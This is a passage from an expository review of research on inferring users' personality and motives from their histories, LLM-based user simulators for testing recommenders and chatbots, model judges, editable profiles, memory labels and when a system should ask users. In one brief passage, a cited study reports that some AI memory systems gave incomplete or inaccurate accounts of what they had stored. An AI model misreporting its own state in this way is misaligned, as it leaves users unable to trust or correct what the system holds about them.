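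Fifteen messages is very little, and real histories may reveal more. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained small language models to sort the users into three levels of each personality trait. The models beat chance in several cases, especially when judging extraversion from conversations about relationships and personal reflection, where their accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline. The subject of a conversation may matter more than its length, because *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) found that personality did not reliably predict how much people wrote or how many questions they asked.

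Even long personal accounts do not guarantee a good estimate of personality. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models interviews in which 518 adults talked about their lives and stressful experiences. No correlation between the models' personality scores and the questionnaire scores exceeded 0.27. Yet when the researchers ran one model three times, it gave nearly the same scores each time, so it would have passed the fortune-telling users' test of repeating the prompt.

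A follow-up, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (2026), by Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, trained GPT-4.1 mini on four fifths of these interviews and the matching questionnaire scores, and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation for conscientiousness was 0.72, compared with 0.25 when the earlier study only prompted the same model. The interviews therefore contained evidence that the model had missed with prompting alone. However, they came from five groups, including firefighters, hospital patients and first-year students, who answered different questions. Some of the improvement may have come from the model learning each group's typical scores.

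Other results are more favourable to untrained models. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), seven commercial models scored video diaries and recordings of people's streams of thought. The scores agreed with people's ratings of their own personalities about as well as ratings by friends and relatives usually do. They also helped predict daily behaviour and mental health, which is stronger evidence because it does not depend only on how people describe themselves. A diary probably contains more of what a person thinks and feels than an interview about a past emergency does.

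### Two assessments that people found equally accurate

Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, measured both whether people recognised themselves in a chatbot-based personality profile and whether that profile agreed with a questionnaire. Thirty-three people had 20 short conversations with a chatbot and then filled in a 50-item questionnaire. They saw their scores from both methods and rated how accurate each was. The average accuracy rating was about 4 out of 5 for both methods on every trait, with no significant differences between them.

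But the two sets of scores agreed only moderately. Correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, and the average scores for both traits also differed significantly. If the chatbot places someone well above average for agreeableness and the questionnaire places her below it, at least one is wrong, yet she may accept both. People who found one assessment accurate also tended to find the other accurate, so the accuracy ratings may partly reflect how generous each person is.

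The study is small, and people with no exact number in mind can accept moderately different scores as close enough. It also lacked a control like Deezer's. Forer's students gave 4.3 out of 5 to a description taken from an astrology book, so without a stranger's scores for comparison, we can't tell how much of either method's 4 out of 5 reflects accuracy.

### When is the person the best judge?

Matšenas and colleagues acknowledge that a questionnaire is also a form of self-report, so using it to validate a profile is partly circular. It still has an advantage over asking people to approve a finished profile, because they answer before they see what the model inferred about them. In an experiment that Dickson and Kelly describe, students read an astrological profile that called them either high or low in dominance and love of change. When they later took a personality test, those described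 as high rated themselves higher on these traits. Someone who reads in a profile that she avoids difficult decisions may likewise start to remember times when she did.

People can also reject true statements about themselves because they find them unflattering or don't know they are true. Some Deezer employees could not judge remarks about the countries their music came from, because they had never looked up where the artists were born. People are especially unreliable about the causes of their own choices, like the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had influenced them.

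But people are the best, and sometimes the only, source for some of what a profile tries to describe. Another Deezer employee was sad that the profiles left out carioca funk and Afrobeat, which they loved but rarely streamed because they did not know how to find good tracks. Their streaming history made them look indifferent to both genres. A test of how well a profile predicted their streaming would have rewarded it for leaving the genres out, even though recommending them was perhaps the most useful thing Deezer could have done. Similarly, the student whom behavior latticing faulted for cooking with friends could be wrong about how many hours he spent cooking, but he was the authority on whether he minded. If researchers dismissed his objection as defensiveness, nothing he said could count as evidence against the system.

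The woman who opened forty job adverts at midnight would be a good judge of only some statements about her.

| Statement | How to check it without asking whether it sounds right |
|---|---|
| She reads job adverts mostly late at night | Count them in the log |
| Her brother is looking for work | Ask her brother |
| She is more anxious than most people | Use a standard questionnaire and ask people who know her well |
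| She reads more adverts on days when work worries her | Have her record her worries each day, then compare the dates with the log |
| She will stop reading adverts if her company rules out layoffs | Wait and see |
| She cares more about security than salary | See which job she takes if she has a real choice, and ask her why |
| She would regret leaving | Nobody can check this unless she leaves |

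Her fear of losing her job is harder to check. The daily record and her reaction to news about layoffs would both be evidence, but a calm week would not prove that she was unafraid. Researchers would also need her own account, which they could make more informative by borrowing from the Forer and Deezer studies. They could ask for her reasons before showing her any profile. Then they could show her several explanations of why people read job adverts at night, one based on her records and the others on the records of people with very similar logs, and ask which is hers. If people in her position usually picked the right one, the explanations would have to contain something more personal than a common fear.

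## Can a language model simulate a particular user?

Researchers can test a model's account of someone's motives by using it to predict what that person will do in a new situation. Suppose the job site adds a button that shows users what other people in their role earn. If the woman who reads adverts at midnight is preparing to ask for a raise, she would probably press it at once. If she is looking on behalf of her brother, she would have little reason to. To run the test, researchers can tell a language model to act as her, show it the new page and compare its response with hers. A model that acts as a user is called a user simulator.

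A simulator can respond as a user would without having learned what she wants, for example by relying on her habit of clicking the first result. Many developers would not mind, because they build simulators to try out new recommenders before testing them on real customers. A live test can take weeks or months and may give some customers worse service.

### Prompted and trained simulators

*On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (2023) introduced an early simulator called Agent4Rec, which still serves as a standard comparison. *A Survey on LLM-powered Agents for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes how its parts work:

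- The profile contains a language model's summary of the person's tastes and scores for three traits: activity (how much they browse), conformity (how closely their ratings follow other people's) and diversity (how varied their choices are).
- The memory records what the simulated user has done and, separately, how it supposedly felt. The model can add to these records, search them and reflect on them.
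- The action module presents recommendations a page at a time. The model decides what to watch and how to rate it, then goes to the next page or leaves. Afterwards it answers interview questions about the experience.

A simulator of the invented bread-maker might watch a video about dense loaves, record that it was pleased, then leave a page of cake-decorating videos because it was bored. Her log contains no evidence that cake decorating bores her. The language model supplies these feelings, and their effect on what she does next, from its general knowledge of people.

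Another approach is to train a model on what real users did. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) compared this with prompting on 31,865 sessions from 3,526 users of an online shop. The models received the current page and the shopper's earlier clicks and searches, and had to predict the next action. Models that relied on prompts alone did this poorly, and training on recorded clicks made them substantially better. *OPeRA* (2025), a collection of real shopping sessions with the shoppers' stated reasons, suggests that prompts fall short because developers usually train web agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible, whereas real shoppers take less direct routes.

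Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mirroring Users*, trained small models on people's choices of films, books, games, news and other items. Each example gives a person's history, a list of items and the one they chose. Language models write several accounts of how the person might have decided, covering what prompted the choice, what the person noticed about the items and how they weighed them. Training then teaches the small models to prefer accounts that lead to the real choice.

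The best trained model correctly identified which of five items a person had chosen 55.0% of the time across seven datasets, compared with 22.7% before training, 42.2% for GPT-5 and 47.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. Only one dataset, from a news service, recorded which items each person had seen. On that dataset, the trained model scored 34.0%, about the same as GPT-5 (33.2%) and Gemini (34.8%). For the others, the researchers built each list by adding items to the chosen one, so part of the trained model's lead there may come from learning to tell the chosen item from the added ones.

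Writing out reasons did help. With randomly selected examples, models trained on choices and reasons scored 53.9%, compared with 48.3% for models trained on choices alone. However, Wei and colleagues discard any choice that none of the accounts predicts, treating it as noise such as an accidental click. This could remove the people whose reasons the language models failed to think of.

### Averages, spread and individuals

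Simulators can match real people in several senses. Suppose four people visit the job site one evening, and three simulators predict how many adverts each person will open.

| | Ann | Ben | Carla | Dev | Average | Standard deviation | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | 0 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 15.8 | – |
| Simulator A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Simulator B | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 15.8 | 30 |
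| Simulator C | 0 | 15 | 30 | 35 | 20 | 13.7 | 2.5 |

All three simulators match the population's average, which is enough to estimate the site's total traffic. Simulator B also matches the spread between people, so it correctly predicts that two visitors will open more than 25 adverts. But it identifies the wrong two, and it predicts individuals less accurately than Simulator A, which makes the same prediction for everyone. Only Simulator C would be much use for helping Ann.

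Some simulators aim only to match how groups answer. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reproduces survey answers without using interviews or records of individuals. On questions held back from training, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Even here, the simple method of using the national figures for every group comes close, at 5.6%.

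*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tests simulators of individuals, known as digital twins. The researchers gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then ran 19 new studies on the same people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job. To score accuracy, the researchers divided the average error by the width of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83.

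| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation between people's answers and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (same prompt for everyone) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy hardly depended on information about the person, because guesses near the middle of a scale are rarely far wrong. The correlation is more informative because it measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. Using the full answers raised the correlation to 0.20, which accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people's answers.

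The twins did not match the population very well either. Their answers varied too little, and their average on each outcome was off by about a third of a standard deviation. The average answer of ten real people would typically be about as accurate.

### Simulating 1,052 interviewees

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered survey questions, played economic games for real money and repeated everything two weeks later. The researchers have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, which received one person's material at a time and had to answer as that person.

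Participants who answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time. It would be unreasonable to expect a simulator to do much better, so researchers often divide its accuracy by this figure. The simulations based on interviews were right 69.4% of the time, or 87% after scaling. An earlier version of the study reported 85%.

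The scaled figure is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, or 75% after scaling. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% a simulator closes. Demographic facts closed only about a twentieth of it (60.4%), interviews closed half, and interviews combined with survey answers closed two thirds (72.8%). Compared with simulations given only demographic facts, the combined simulations also had about half the error in averages and less than half the shortfall in spread.

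A language model can therefore learn a lot about particular people who have talked about themselves for two hours. The improvement did not extend to the economic games, where participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. The average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.21 when the participants played again themselves. The simulated players were still too rational, like the models that predicted gambles. A model that better predicts what people say about religion or the police may not better predict what they do.

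Peng and colleagues raise two doubts about the earlier version that help explain why their own results look so much worse. First, the interviews may have overlapped with the test questions. Park and colleagues have since removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. Second, the earlier version calculated correlations across questions for each person. Such a correlation can be high even for a simulator that gives everyone identical answers, because nearly everyone agrees more with some statements than with others.

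A conventional statistical method that learned from other participants' answers to the same questions scored 72.6%, about the same as the combined simulations. Unlike that method, the language model can answer questions that nobody has asked before.

### Simulated users in conversation

A survey respondent picks one answer at a time, but a user talking to an assistant also decides what to ask, what to object to and when to stop. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. Both groups used an assistant to plan trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a skill.

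The simulated users were polite in 99.8% of conversations. Real users were polite in 4.7% and neutral in almost all the others. Simulated users gave only positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, while most real users gave none. Simulated users promised to follow the advice in 96% of conversations, compared with 14% for real users. They also wrote messages nearly five times as long and more often asked for a complete plan at the start, while real users tended to work towards one in steps.

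These habits could mislead anyone who used the simulated users to test an assistant. On a scale from 0 to 2, the simulated users rated the advice 1.997 for practical usefulness. Human readers of the same conversations rated it 1.82, and real users rated the advice in their own conversations 1.57. The real users had talked to a wider range of assistants, which may partly explain why their ratings were lower. Even so, a simulated user who gives nearly every conversation full marks cannot help a developer find the bad ones.

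Training on one person's messages can remove much of this artificial manner. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, studied people who chat with role-playing characters for entertainment. Five volunteers wrote about a thousand messages each, and the researchers trained a separate model on each volunteer's conversations, including when they chose to leave. A judge then saw a real message and a simulated one for the same point in a conversation and tried to pick the real one. If the imitation were perfect, the judge would pick the simulated message half the time. It picked the trained simulators' messages 56% of the time, and those from a prompted model with a written profile of the user 24% of the time.

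One volunteer's simulator fooled the judge 68% of the time, so its messages looked more human to the judge than the volunteer's own. This shows how well the models learned the way people write. In a second test, another judge compared simulated messages with earlier ones by the same volunteer and scored how closely they resembled that person. The trained simulators scored 78 out of 100, and the model with a profile scored 62. Tone and pacing could account for much of the resemblance, and the volunteers were not asked in either test why they had written what they did.

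### Trait interference

A simulator may also let a trait in its profile affect behavior it shouldn't. In Agent4Rec, the activity trait is supposed to determine how long a simulated user browses, while other parts of the profile determine what the user likes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found that raising activity also makes the simulated user less choosy. They call this trait interference.

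Researchers tested Agent4Rec and a later simulator, SimUSER, on lists of 20 films or CDs, shown four to a page with the best matches first. They took simulated users with low activity, changed only that trait to high, and showed them the same pages again. On any given page, the more active version picked items whose descriptions were less similar to its profile.

The researchers then checked the pages against each person's real history. They identified the person's five favourite categories and calculated how many of these an average item in the history belonged to, giving recent sessions more weight. The highly active simulators kept browsing pages that fell further below this standard. This is partly because the lists get worse towards the end, so anyone who browses longer will see poorer pages, but a person with firm tastes would have had a reason to stop browsing.

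Real users show the opposite tendency. People who rated more films gave lower ratings on average (a rank correlation of −0.37), as did people who rated more CDs, though only slightly (−0.07). These correlations compare different people, and those who watch many films may have already seen the ones they like most and moved on to others they like less. Still, the correlations don't support the idea that active users are easier to please.

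The interference distorts satisfaction scores, which developers use to compare recommenders. The table shows the average scores from Agent4Rec for films.

| Share of the list that suits the user | Low activity | High activity |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.18 | 7.44 |
| A quarter | 3.15 | 6.99 |
| A tenth | 3.06 | 6.51 |

A highly active simulated user who was recommended mostly unsuitable films had twice the satisfaction score of an inactive one who was given a much better list. Raising the user's conformity or diversity barely changed the score. A company could therefore appear to improve its recommender just by simulating more active users.

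Kim and colleagues blame the lack of an explicit standard for when a page is good enough. A language model may also take "active" to mean enthusiastic, which adds a motive the trait was never meant to imply. To fix the problem, the researchers compare each page with the person's history and tell the model whether the page falls above, near or below that person's usual standard. The simulated user must leave after two poor pages in a row. These changes reduced both the excess browsing and the inflated satisfaction, partly by taking the decision away from the language model.

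Before this correction, GPT-4o rated SimUSER 4.26 out of 5 for resembling a real user. GPT-4o evidently did not penalise the simulator much for browsing through films it should have disliked.

### What model judges missed

Researchers often use one language model to simulate the user and another to judge whether that user would be satisfied. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, checked this method against real users. Of the 31 personalisation papers they surveyed from a leading 2025 conference, only two included studies with the systems' intended users.

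MyScholarQA helps researchers find and summarise scientific papers. It infers a profile from papers that the user selects, proposes ways to tailor the answer, such as adding a section on a certain method, and then writes a report. Its developers first tested it on simulated users, each represented by a set of one author's published papers. The system did well on most measures. For instance, a model judge found that 97% of the statements in the best profiles did not contradict the papers they cited.

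The team then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each. The participants brought five papers and three questions of their own, and thought aloud as they accepted, edited or rejected the system's output. They were satisfied with 73% of it. The researchers used their objections to identify nine common errors that the earlier tests had missed.

Some profiles presented a feature of one paper as a general habit of the researcher. Others included statements that are true of most people in the field, such as "You enumerate contributions", much like the lines in Forer's personality sketch. Many proposed changes to the report were too narrow or strayed from what the person had asked. Participants also rejected some statements that were accurate but unimportant to them, and comparing a profile with the papers can't show which statements matter to the researcher.

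Finally, the researchers tested whether model judges could have caught these errors if told what to look for. Four models received the material the user had seen, a definition of the error and six examples, and predicted whether the user had liked each item. Liked items outnumbered disliked ones two to one, so a judge that always answered "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better.

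The test was hard because one of the two liked items was always the closest in style to the disliked one. Balepur and colleagues also accept that another prompt, or training on more data, might work. Zhu, Du and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They gave a model about a thousand satisfaction ratings from each of five volunteers and had it write scoring rules for each person. When a judge used these rules to decide which of two replies the volunteer had rated higher, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 51% for general rules and 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 71% and 74% for two volunteers but only 53% to 54% for the other three. The judge also saw the volunteer's next message. Much of the evidence about what people liked came from these reactions, since the average fell to 55% without them.

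### Ranking systems with imperfect simulators

Defenders of simulators can reply that developers usually need to know which of two systems is better, rather than what one user thinks, and that an error affecting both systems equally will not change the answer. In Agent4Rec, the satisfaction scores are a poor guide to how satisfied anyone would be, but at each level of activity the better list still gets the higher score. The ranking goes wrong if the two systems are tested on different mixes of simulated users, or if one benefits more from the error. For example, simulated users who praise every complete plan would favour an assistant that writes long plans over one that asks a sensible question first.

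The most direct evidence for the reply comes from *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026). Its simulator, ContextSim, generates a daily schedule for each simulated user, who might be looking for dinner at home, tired and on a small budget. It also learns from explanations that a language model wrote for people's past choices. The researchers ran it on 55 past experiments from a food recommendation service, using only information from before each experiment. Its estimates of how many pages people would visit followed the real results more closely than those of three earlier simulators.

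They then used simulators to choose the settings of a live recommender. People viewed 52.1% of the recommended items with the original settings, 53.5% with settings chosen by a standard accuracy score, 56.1% with SimUSER's and 58.9% with ContextSim's. SimUSER's result suggests that a simulator can apparently pick better settings even if it often acts out of character. SimUSER suffers from trait interference, and when GPT-4o compared its actions and stated reasons with the personas it was playing, it found them coherent only 29% of the time.

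These results call for some caution because the data are private and the researchers work for the company that developed both simulators. The figures come from logs collected after the new settings went live, so unless the versions ran side by side, a change in season or customers could explain part of the difference. The gains are also in engagement rather than welfare.

Simulated choices can improve a recommender too. Wei and colleagues showed recommendations to their trained simulator, added its choices to the training data of several recommenders, and tested those recommenders on real people's choices. For one film recommender, the share of real choices that appeared in the top ten rose from 8.8% to 10.0%. Choices from the untrained model raised it to 9.5%. For one game recommender, the untrained model's choices lowered the share in the top five from 5.2% to 4.6%, while the trained model's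 raised it to 5.6%.

The Chinese video and shopping platform Kuaishou uses a simulated user more modestly. *SR-Agent* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reviews recommendations from a customer's point of view and reports faults, such as three nearly identical pairs of shoes near the top. Other parts of the system work out the cause and propose a change to the rules that arrange the list. People check each change, then use a live test to decide whether to keep it. In a month-long comparison, the system increased orders by 0.71% and the variety of categories that people clicked by 0.48%. This is good evidence that simulated complaints can be useful, though Kuaishou relied on real customers' behavior to judge the changes.

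The evidence is less direct for chatbots. *Know You First and Be You Better* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator trained on real conversations and on user profiles inferred from them. It reports that the simulator's evaluations of language models agree closely with established benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure what the simulated people would have preferred.

A developer can check whether a simulator ranks systems correctly only by comparing its rankings with real results, as the food service could with its 55 experiments. A simulator that matched past results may still misrank a system unlike any of those tested, and these are the systems a developer would most like to avoid testing live. Bougie and colleagues describe simulated users as a complement to real feedback, not a replacement.

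Even a correct overall ranking may not show which system is best for a particular person. When Zhu, Du and colleagues had their five simulators talk to 16 role-playing models, four models each came first for at least one volunteer, though often by small margins. GPT-5.4, which led the overall ranking, came first for none of them. The volunteers have not ranked all 16 models themselves, so nobody knows whether they would agree with their simulators.

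## When should a system ask the user instead of inferring?

A job site could ask a woman why she is reading adverts at midnight. But questions take time and attention, so the site needs a rule for deciding when to ask.

### When a question is worth its cost

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, set out a rule for when a program should ask the user, in interfaces where either of them can take the next step. His example, LookOut, read each email a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment, whichever had the highest expected value.

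Suppose the job site could show the woman a salary table or a list of jobs for her brother. The right choice scores 10, the wrong one scores −10, and asking her first subtracts 3. If the site guesses with probability *p* of being right, its expected score is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. If it asks and she answers correctly, it makes the right choice and scores 10 − 3 = 7. The site should therefore ask whenever *p* is below 0.85.

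LookOut's decision was slightly different because the user might not want any help, and would then find even a question annoying. With the same numbers, and a value of 0 for doing nothing, asking is worth 10*p* − 3. The program should then do nothing if *p* is below 0.3, ask if it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and act if it is above 0.7. These thresholds change with circumstances, since an interruption is more disruptive when someone is concentrating, and LookOut let users set the values themselves. When LookOut was unsure, it could also do something less precise, such as opening the calendar at the most likely week if it couldn't determine which day an email referred to.

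The rule works only if *p* is accurate. Suppose a model reports 0.9 but is right 60% of the time. Acting appears to be worth 8 and asking is worth 7, so the system never asks, but acting is actually worth only 20 × 0.6 − 10 = 2. Underconfidence does less harm here, because a model that reports 0.6 but is right 90% of the time asks needlessly and gets 7 instead of 8. General User Models mostly erred toward underconfidence, while a profile that states a guess as a fact in effect gives it a probability of 1. Developers could measure the error by having the system occasionally ask users when it would otherwise have acted.

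A stored answer can also serve more than one decision. Balepur and colleagues found that users of research assistants disliked follow-up questions because they had to explain their needs again for every request. If one answer serves five decisions, the burden of asking falls to 0.6 per decision, and asking is worthwhile up to a probability of 0.97. This assumes the answer stays true, which is more likely for "I'm a nurse" than for "I'm thinking of leaving".

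### Questions written by a language model

LookOut could ask only about calendars, but a language model can write questions about almost anything. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who enjoys tennis articles. They might follow the professional game or want to improve their own serve. One question would tell the system which interest they have, while seeing them read a few more tennis articles might not.

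The study tested the idea with 388 people and GPT-4 on three subjects: which articles people wanted to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some people spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about examples it made up, such as a specific article. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for articles only, labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from what they had told it.

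GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in most comparisons, and yes-or-no questions did so on all three subjects. For articles, open-ended questions were significantly better than labelling examples. The differences on the bread question were not significant. People generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing a paragraph, and often less tiring. No group supplied an interaction history, so the experiment doesn't show how much a few questions would improve predictions based on one.

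Choosing from suggestions can be easier than answering questions. One participant in Balepur and colleagues' study said that picking from MyScholarQA's proposals let them do what they "cannot express in a perfect way". But people's selections also depend on what they think the system can do. Another participant skipped the complex proposals until they felt the system "understood the basics".

### Profiles that users can correct

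A system can also write down its inferences and let the user correct them. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) proposes that recommenders rely entirely on a description short enough for the user to read and edit. In its invented example, someone dislikes the film *The Hangover*, and the system writes that they don't like romantic comedies. The user changes this to say that they dislike films about drunken behaviour but enjoy more refined romantic comedies. The system then recommends *Roman Holiday* instead of *The Waterboy*. Both descriptions fitted the original ratings, so the system needed the user to say which was right.

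Letting users edit their profile helps only if the recommender responds properly to the edits. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) tested a recommender that predicts a person's rating of an item from a written profile. They changed the preference in one profile from romantic comedies to crime thrillers and rescored 330 films and programmes. The predicted ratings rose by similar amounts for romance, action and crime, so the ranking hardly changed. Crime's share of the top fifty went from 28% to 30%.

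The researchers trace the problem to the recommender's training, which taught it to predict the ratings people gave to items they had already chosen. It used the profile mainly to judge how high a person's ratings tend to be. When it was given item descriptions and had to pick out an item someone had liked from among 99 they had never tried, it did no better than chance. Ranking items by popularity worked better. A user who saw only the profile page could easily miss this. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) reports interviews in which people felt more in control and trusted a recommender more when they could see and influence how it worked. An edit box might produce some of that trust even if it had very little effect.

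Instagram provides better evidence that edits can work. Its "Your Algorithm" page lists interests that Meta has inferred and lets users add or remove interests. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) is Meta's own account of the system, which stores users' edits separately from its inferences and gives the edits priority until the user changes them. On the day people added interests, those who then watched more than ten videos received a matching video for an average of 80% of their new interests. In a randomised comparison, switching off the parts of the system that respond to added interests lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points. Removing an interest is less reliable. An extra filter reduced how often removed interests came back the same day, but only by 12%.

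In a separate review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of their displayed interests as accurate. When they rejected one, the most common reason (41%) was that they had watched the videos without being interested in the subject. Another 29% of rejections were of passing interests. These are typical inversion problems, because the system inferred an incorrect interest from a correct viewing record.

Users who had added interests liked 11.6% of the matching videos and 9.9% of their other recommendations. But they spent 10% less time on the matching videos and skipped them slightly more often. The matching videos may have been less well chosen, since the system knew less about the new interests. People may also, like the Netflix users with highbrow watch lists, want to see things that hold their attention less well. A company that judged the edits by viewing time alone would conclude that its users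 were wrong about their interests.

It is less clear how many people would bother to edit a profile. Radlinski and colleagues argue that editing must take little effort and bring visible results quickly. Records from ChatGPT suggest that most people let the system decide what to remember. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 4% of 2,050 memories ChatGPT had stored about its users followed an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 4.6%, for 7,051 memory updates. These figures cover requests made in conversation, so they don't show how often people correct memories on the settings page.

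### What users can see and change

OpenAI's help page told users around February 2026, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". According to OpenAI's documentation, users can review, change and delete memories, but ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, so users can control most memories only after ChatGPT has stored them. Dash and colleagues found that about half of the memories they examined contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

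Pages like these show only part of what a system can infer. Instagram displays a selection from a longer list of interests, and its recommender also uses embeddings that users can't read. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a chatbot's memories from the conclusions a model can draw from them. If the woman deleted "afraid of failure" but left her conversations in place, a model that reread them could reach the same conclusion.

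Telling an assistant to forget something may not work. *HEAMS* (2026) tested memory systems for AI agents with 100 requests to delete a memory and 164 to change one, and most requests failed. Some systems also gave incomplete or inaccurate accounts of what they had stored. *HEAMS* therefore recommends letting people see and edit the stored memories directly.

### Labels that show where a statement came from

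The job site could apply the three labels that Sun, Zhang and Sheng recommend to what it stores about the woman:

| Statement | Label | Evidence | How the site could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother is looking for work | Said by the user | Her message to the site's assistant | Rely on it until she says otherwise |
| She prefers to look at adverts at night | Inferred | The times at which she opened forty adverts | Choose when to send new adverts |
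| She is afraid of losing her job | Guess | None that favours fear over other motives | Ask before acting on it |

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each memory ChatGPT had stored about a user with that user's messages. GPT-4o judged that 77% of the memories repeated or paraphrased what the user had said, 14% followed logically from it, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". This is probably true, but the user could have been choosing music for a friend. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o could not see.

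Even the label "said by the user" can be wrong. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 people a total of 215 inferences from their own ChatGPT conversations, with links to the source messages. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the system attributed a detail from it to the participant. Another objected that the system had inferred a habit from a single request, saying "I only asked you one time". Links to the source messages make these mistakes easy to spot.

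*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) describes trust labels for memories that would help with pasted text. The program trusts what the user says, but it marks anything a model writes after reading an outside document as untrusted and deletes it after twenty sessions. If the program merges two memories, the result gets the lower of their trust levels, which would stop a guess from turning into a fact when a system rewrites its profile of the user. The model sees these labels when it decides whether to use a memory or ask the user.

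Many systems could not add such labels later because they don't keep the evidence. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), the memory system Mem0 loses a memory's source when it updates the memory, and another system, Memobase, deletes its sources. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the source when the system first writes a memory, since a later check would otherwise have to rely on the memory's wording alone.

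Even when a label is accurate, users may be comfortable with some parties using it but not others. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study rated their comfort with the AI company using an inference at 3.75 out of 5 on average, but their comfort with advertisers using it at only 2.58. The woman might be happy for an assistant, but not a recruiter, to know that she is thinking of leaving.

### The limits of asking

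The woman's answer might not lead the site to the right choice, though the rule for asking assumed it would. People can be wrong about their own reasons, as the stocking experiment showed, and they can misstate simple preferences. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu".

If the woman's answers led to the right choice only 80% of the time, asking would be worth 20 × 0.8 − 10 − 3 = 3. The site should then act on its own guess whenever *p* is above 0.65. It could also ask her an easier question, such as whether the jobs are for her, which she can answer even though she may not know why she reads adverts at midnight.

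Answers also depend on how a question describes the situation. In one experiment, students imagined running an airline that had spent most of its research budget on a plane when a rival built a better and cheaper one. When asked whether to spend the last $1 million, 85% said yes. When the question didn't mention the money already spent, most said no, even though neither choice could recover that money.

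A question can also put an answer into someone's head. Suppose 30% of people with the midnight log are afraid of losing their jobs, and the site asks, "Are you worried about losing your job?" If 90% of the frightened people say yes, but so do 40% of the others because it sounds plausible, the probability that someone who says yes is frightened is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.49

The user's answer has raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.49, but a system that stored the answer as "said by the user" would treat it as settled. An open question, such as "What are you looking for tonight?", does not suggest an answer.

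Li and colleagues looked for this kind of influence and found none. People who had answered GPT-4's questions judged the test cases much like those who had only written a paragraph. But GPT-4 asked about articles, bread and email addresses, and did not explain people's own behaviour to them. Such explanations may be more persuasive, as they were for the students who rated their personalities to match an astrological profile.

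A question about motives can also reveal what the system has inferred. Monteiro and colleagues' participants gave an average comfort rating of 1.74 out of 5 to inferences they found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 4.82 for those they found neither. The penalty for asking a woman at midnight whether she is afraid of losing her job could therefore be much larger than 3. If it were 12, asking would be worth −2 even if her answer was perfectly accurate, and it would be better for the site to do nothing.

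### Helping people work out what they want

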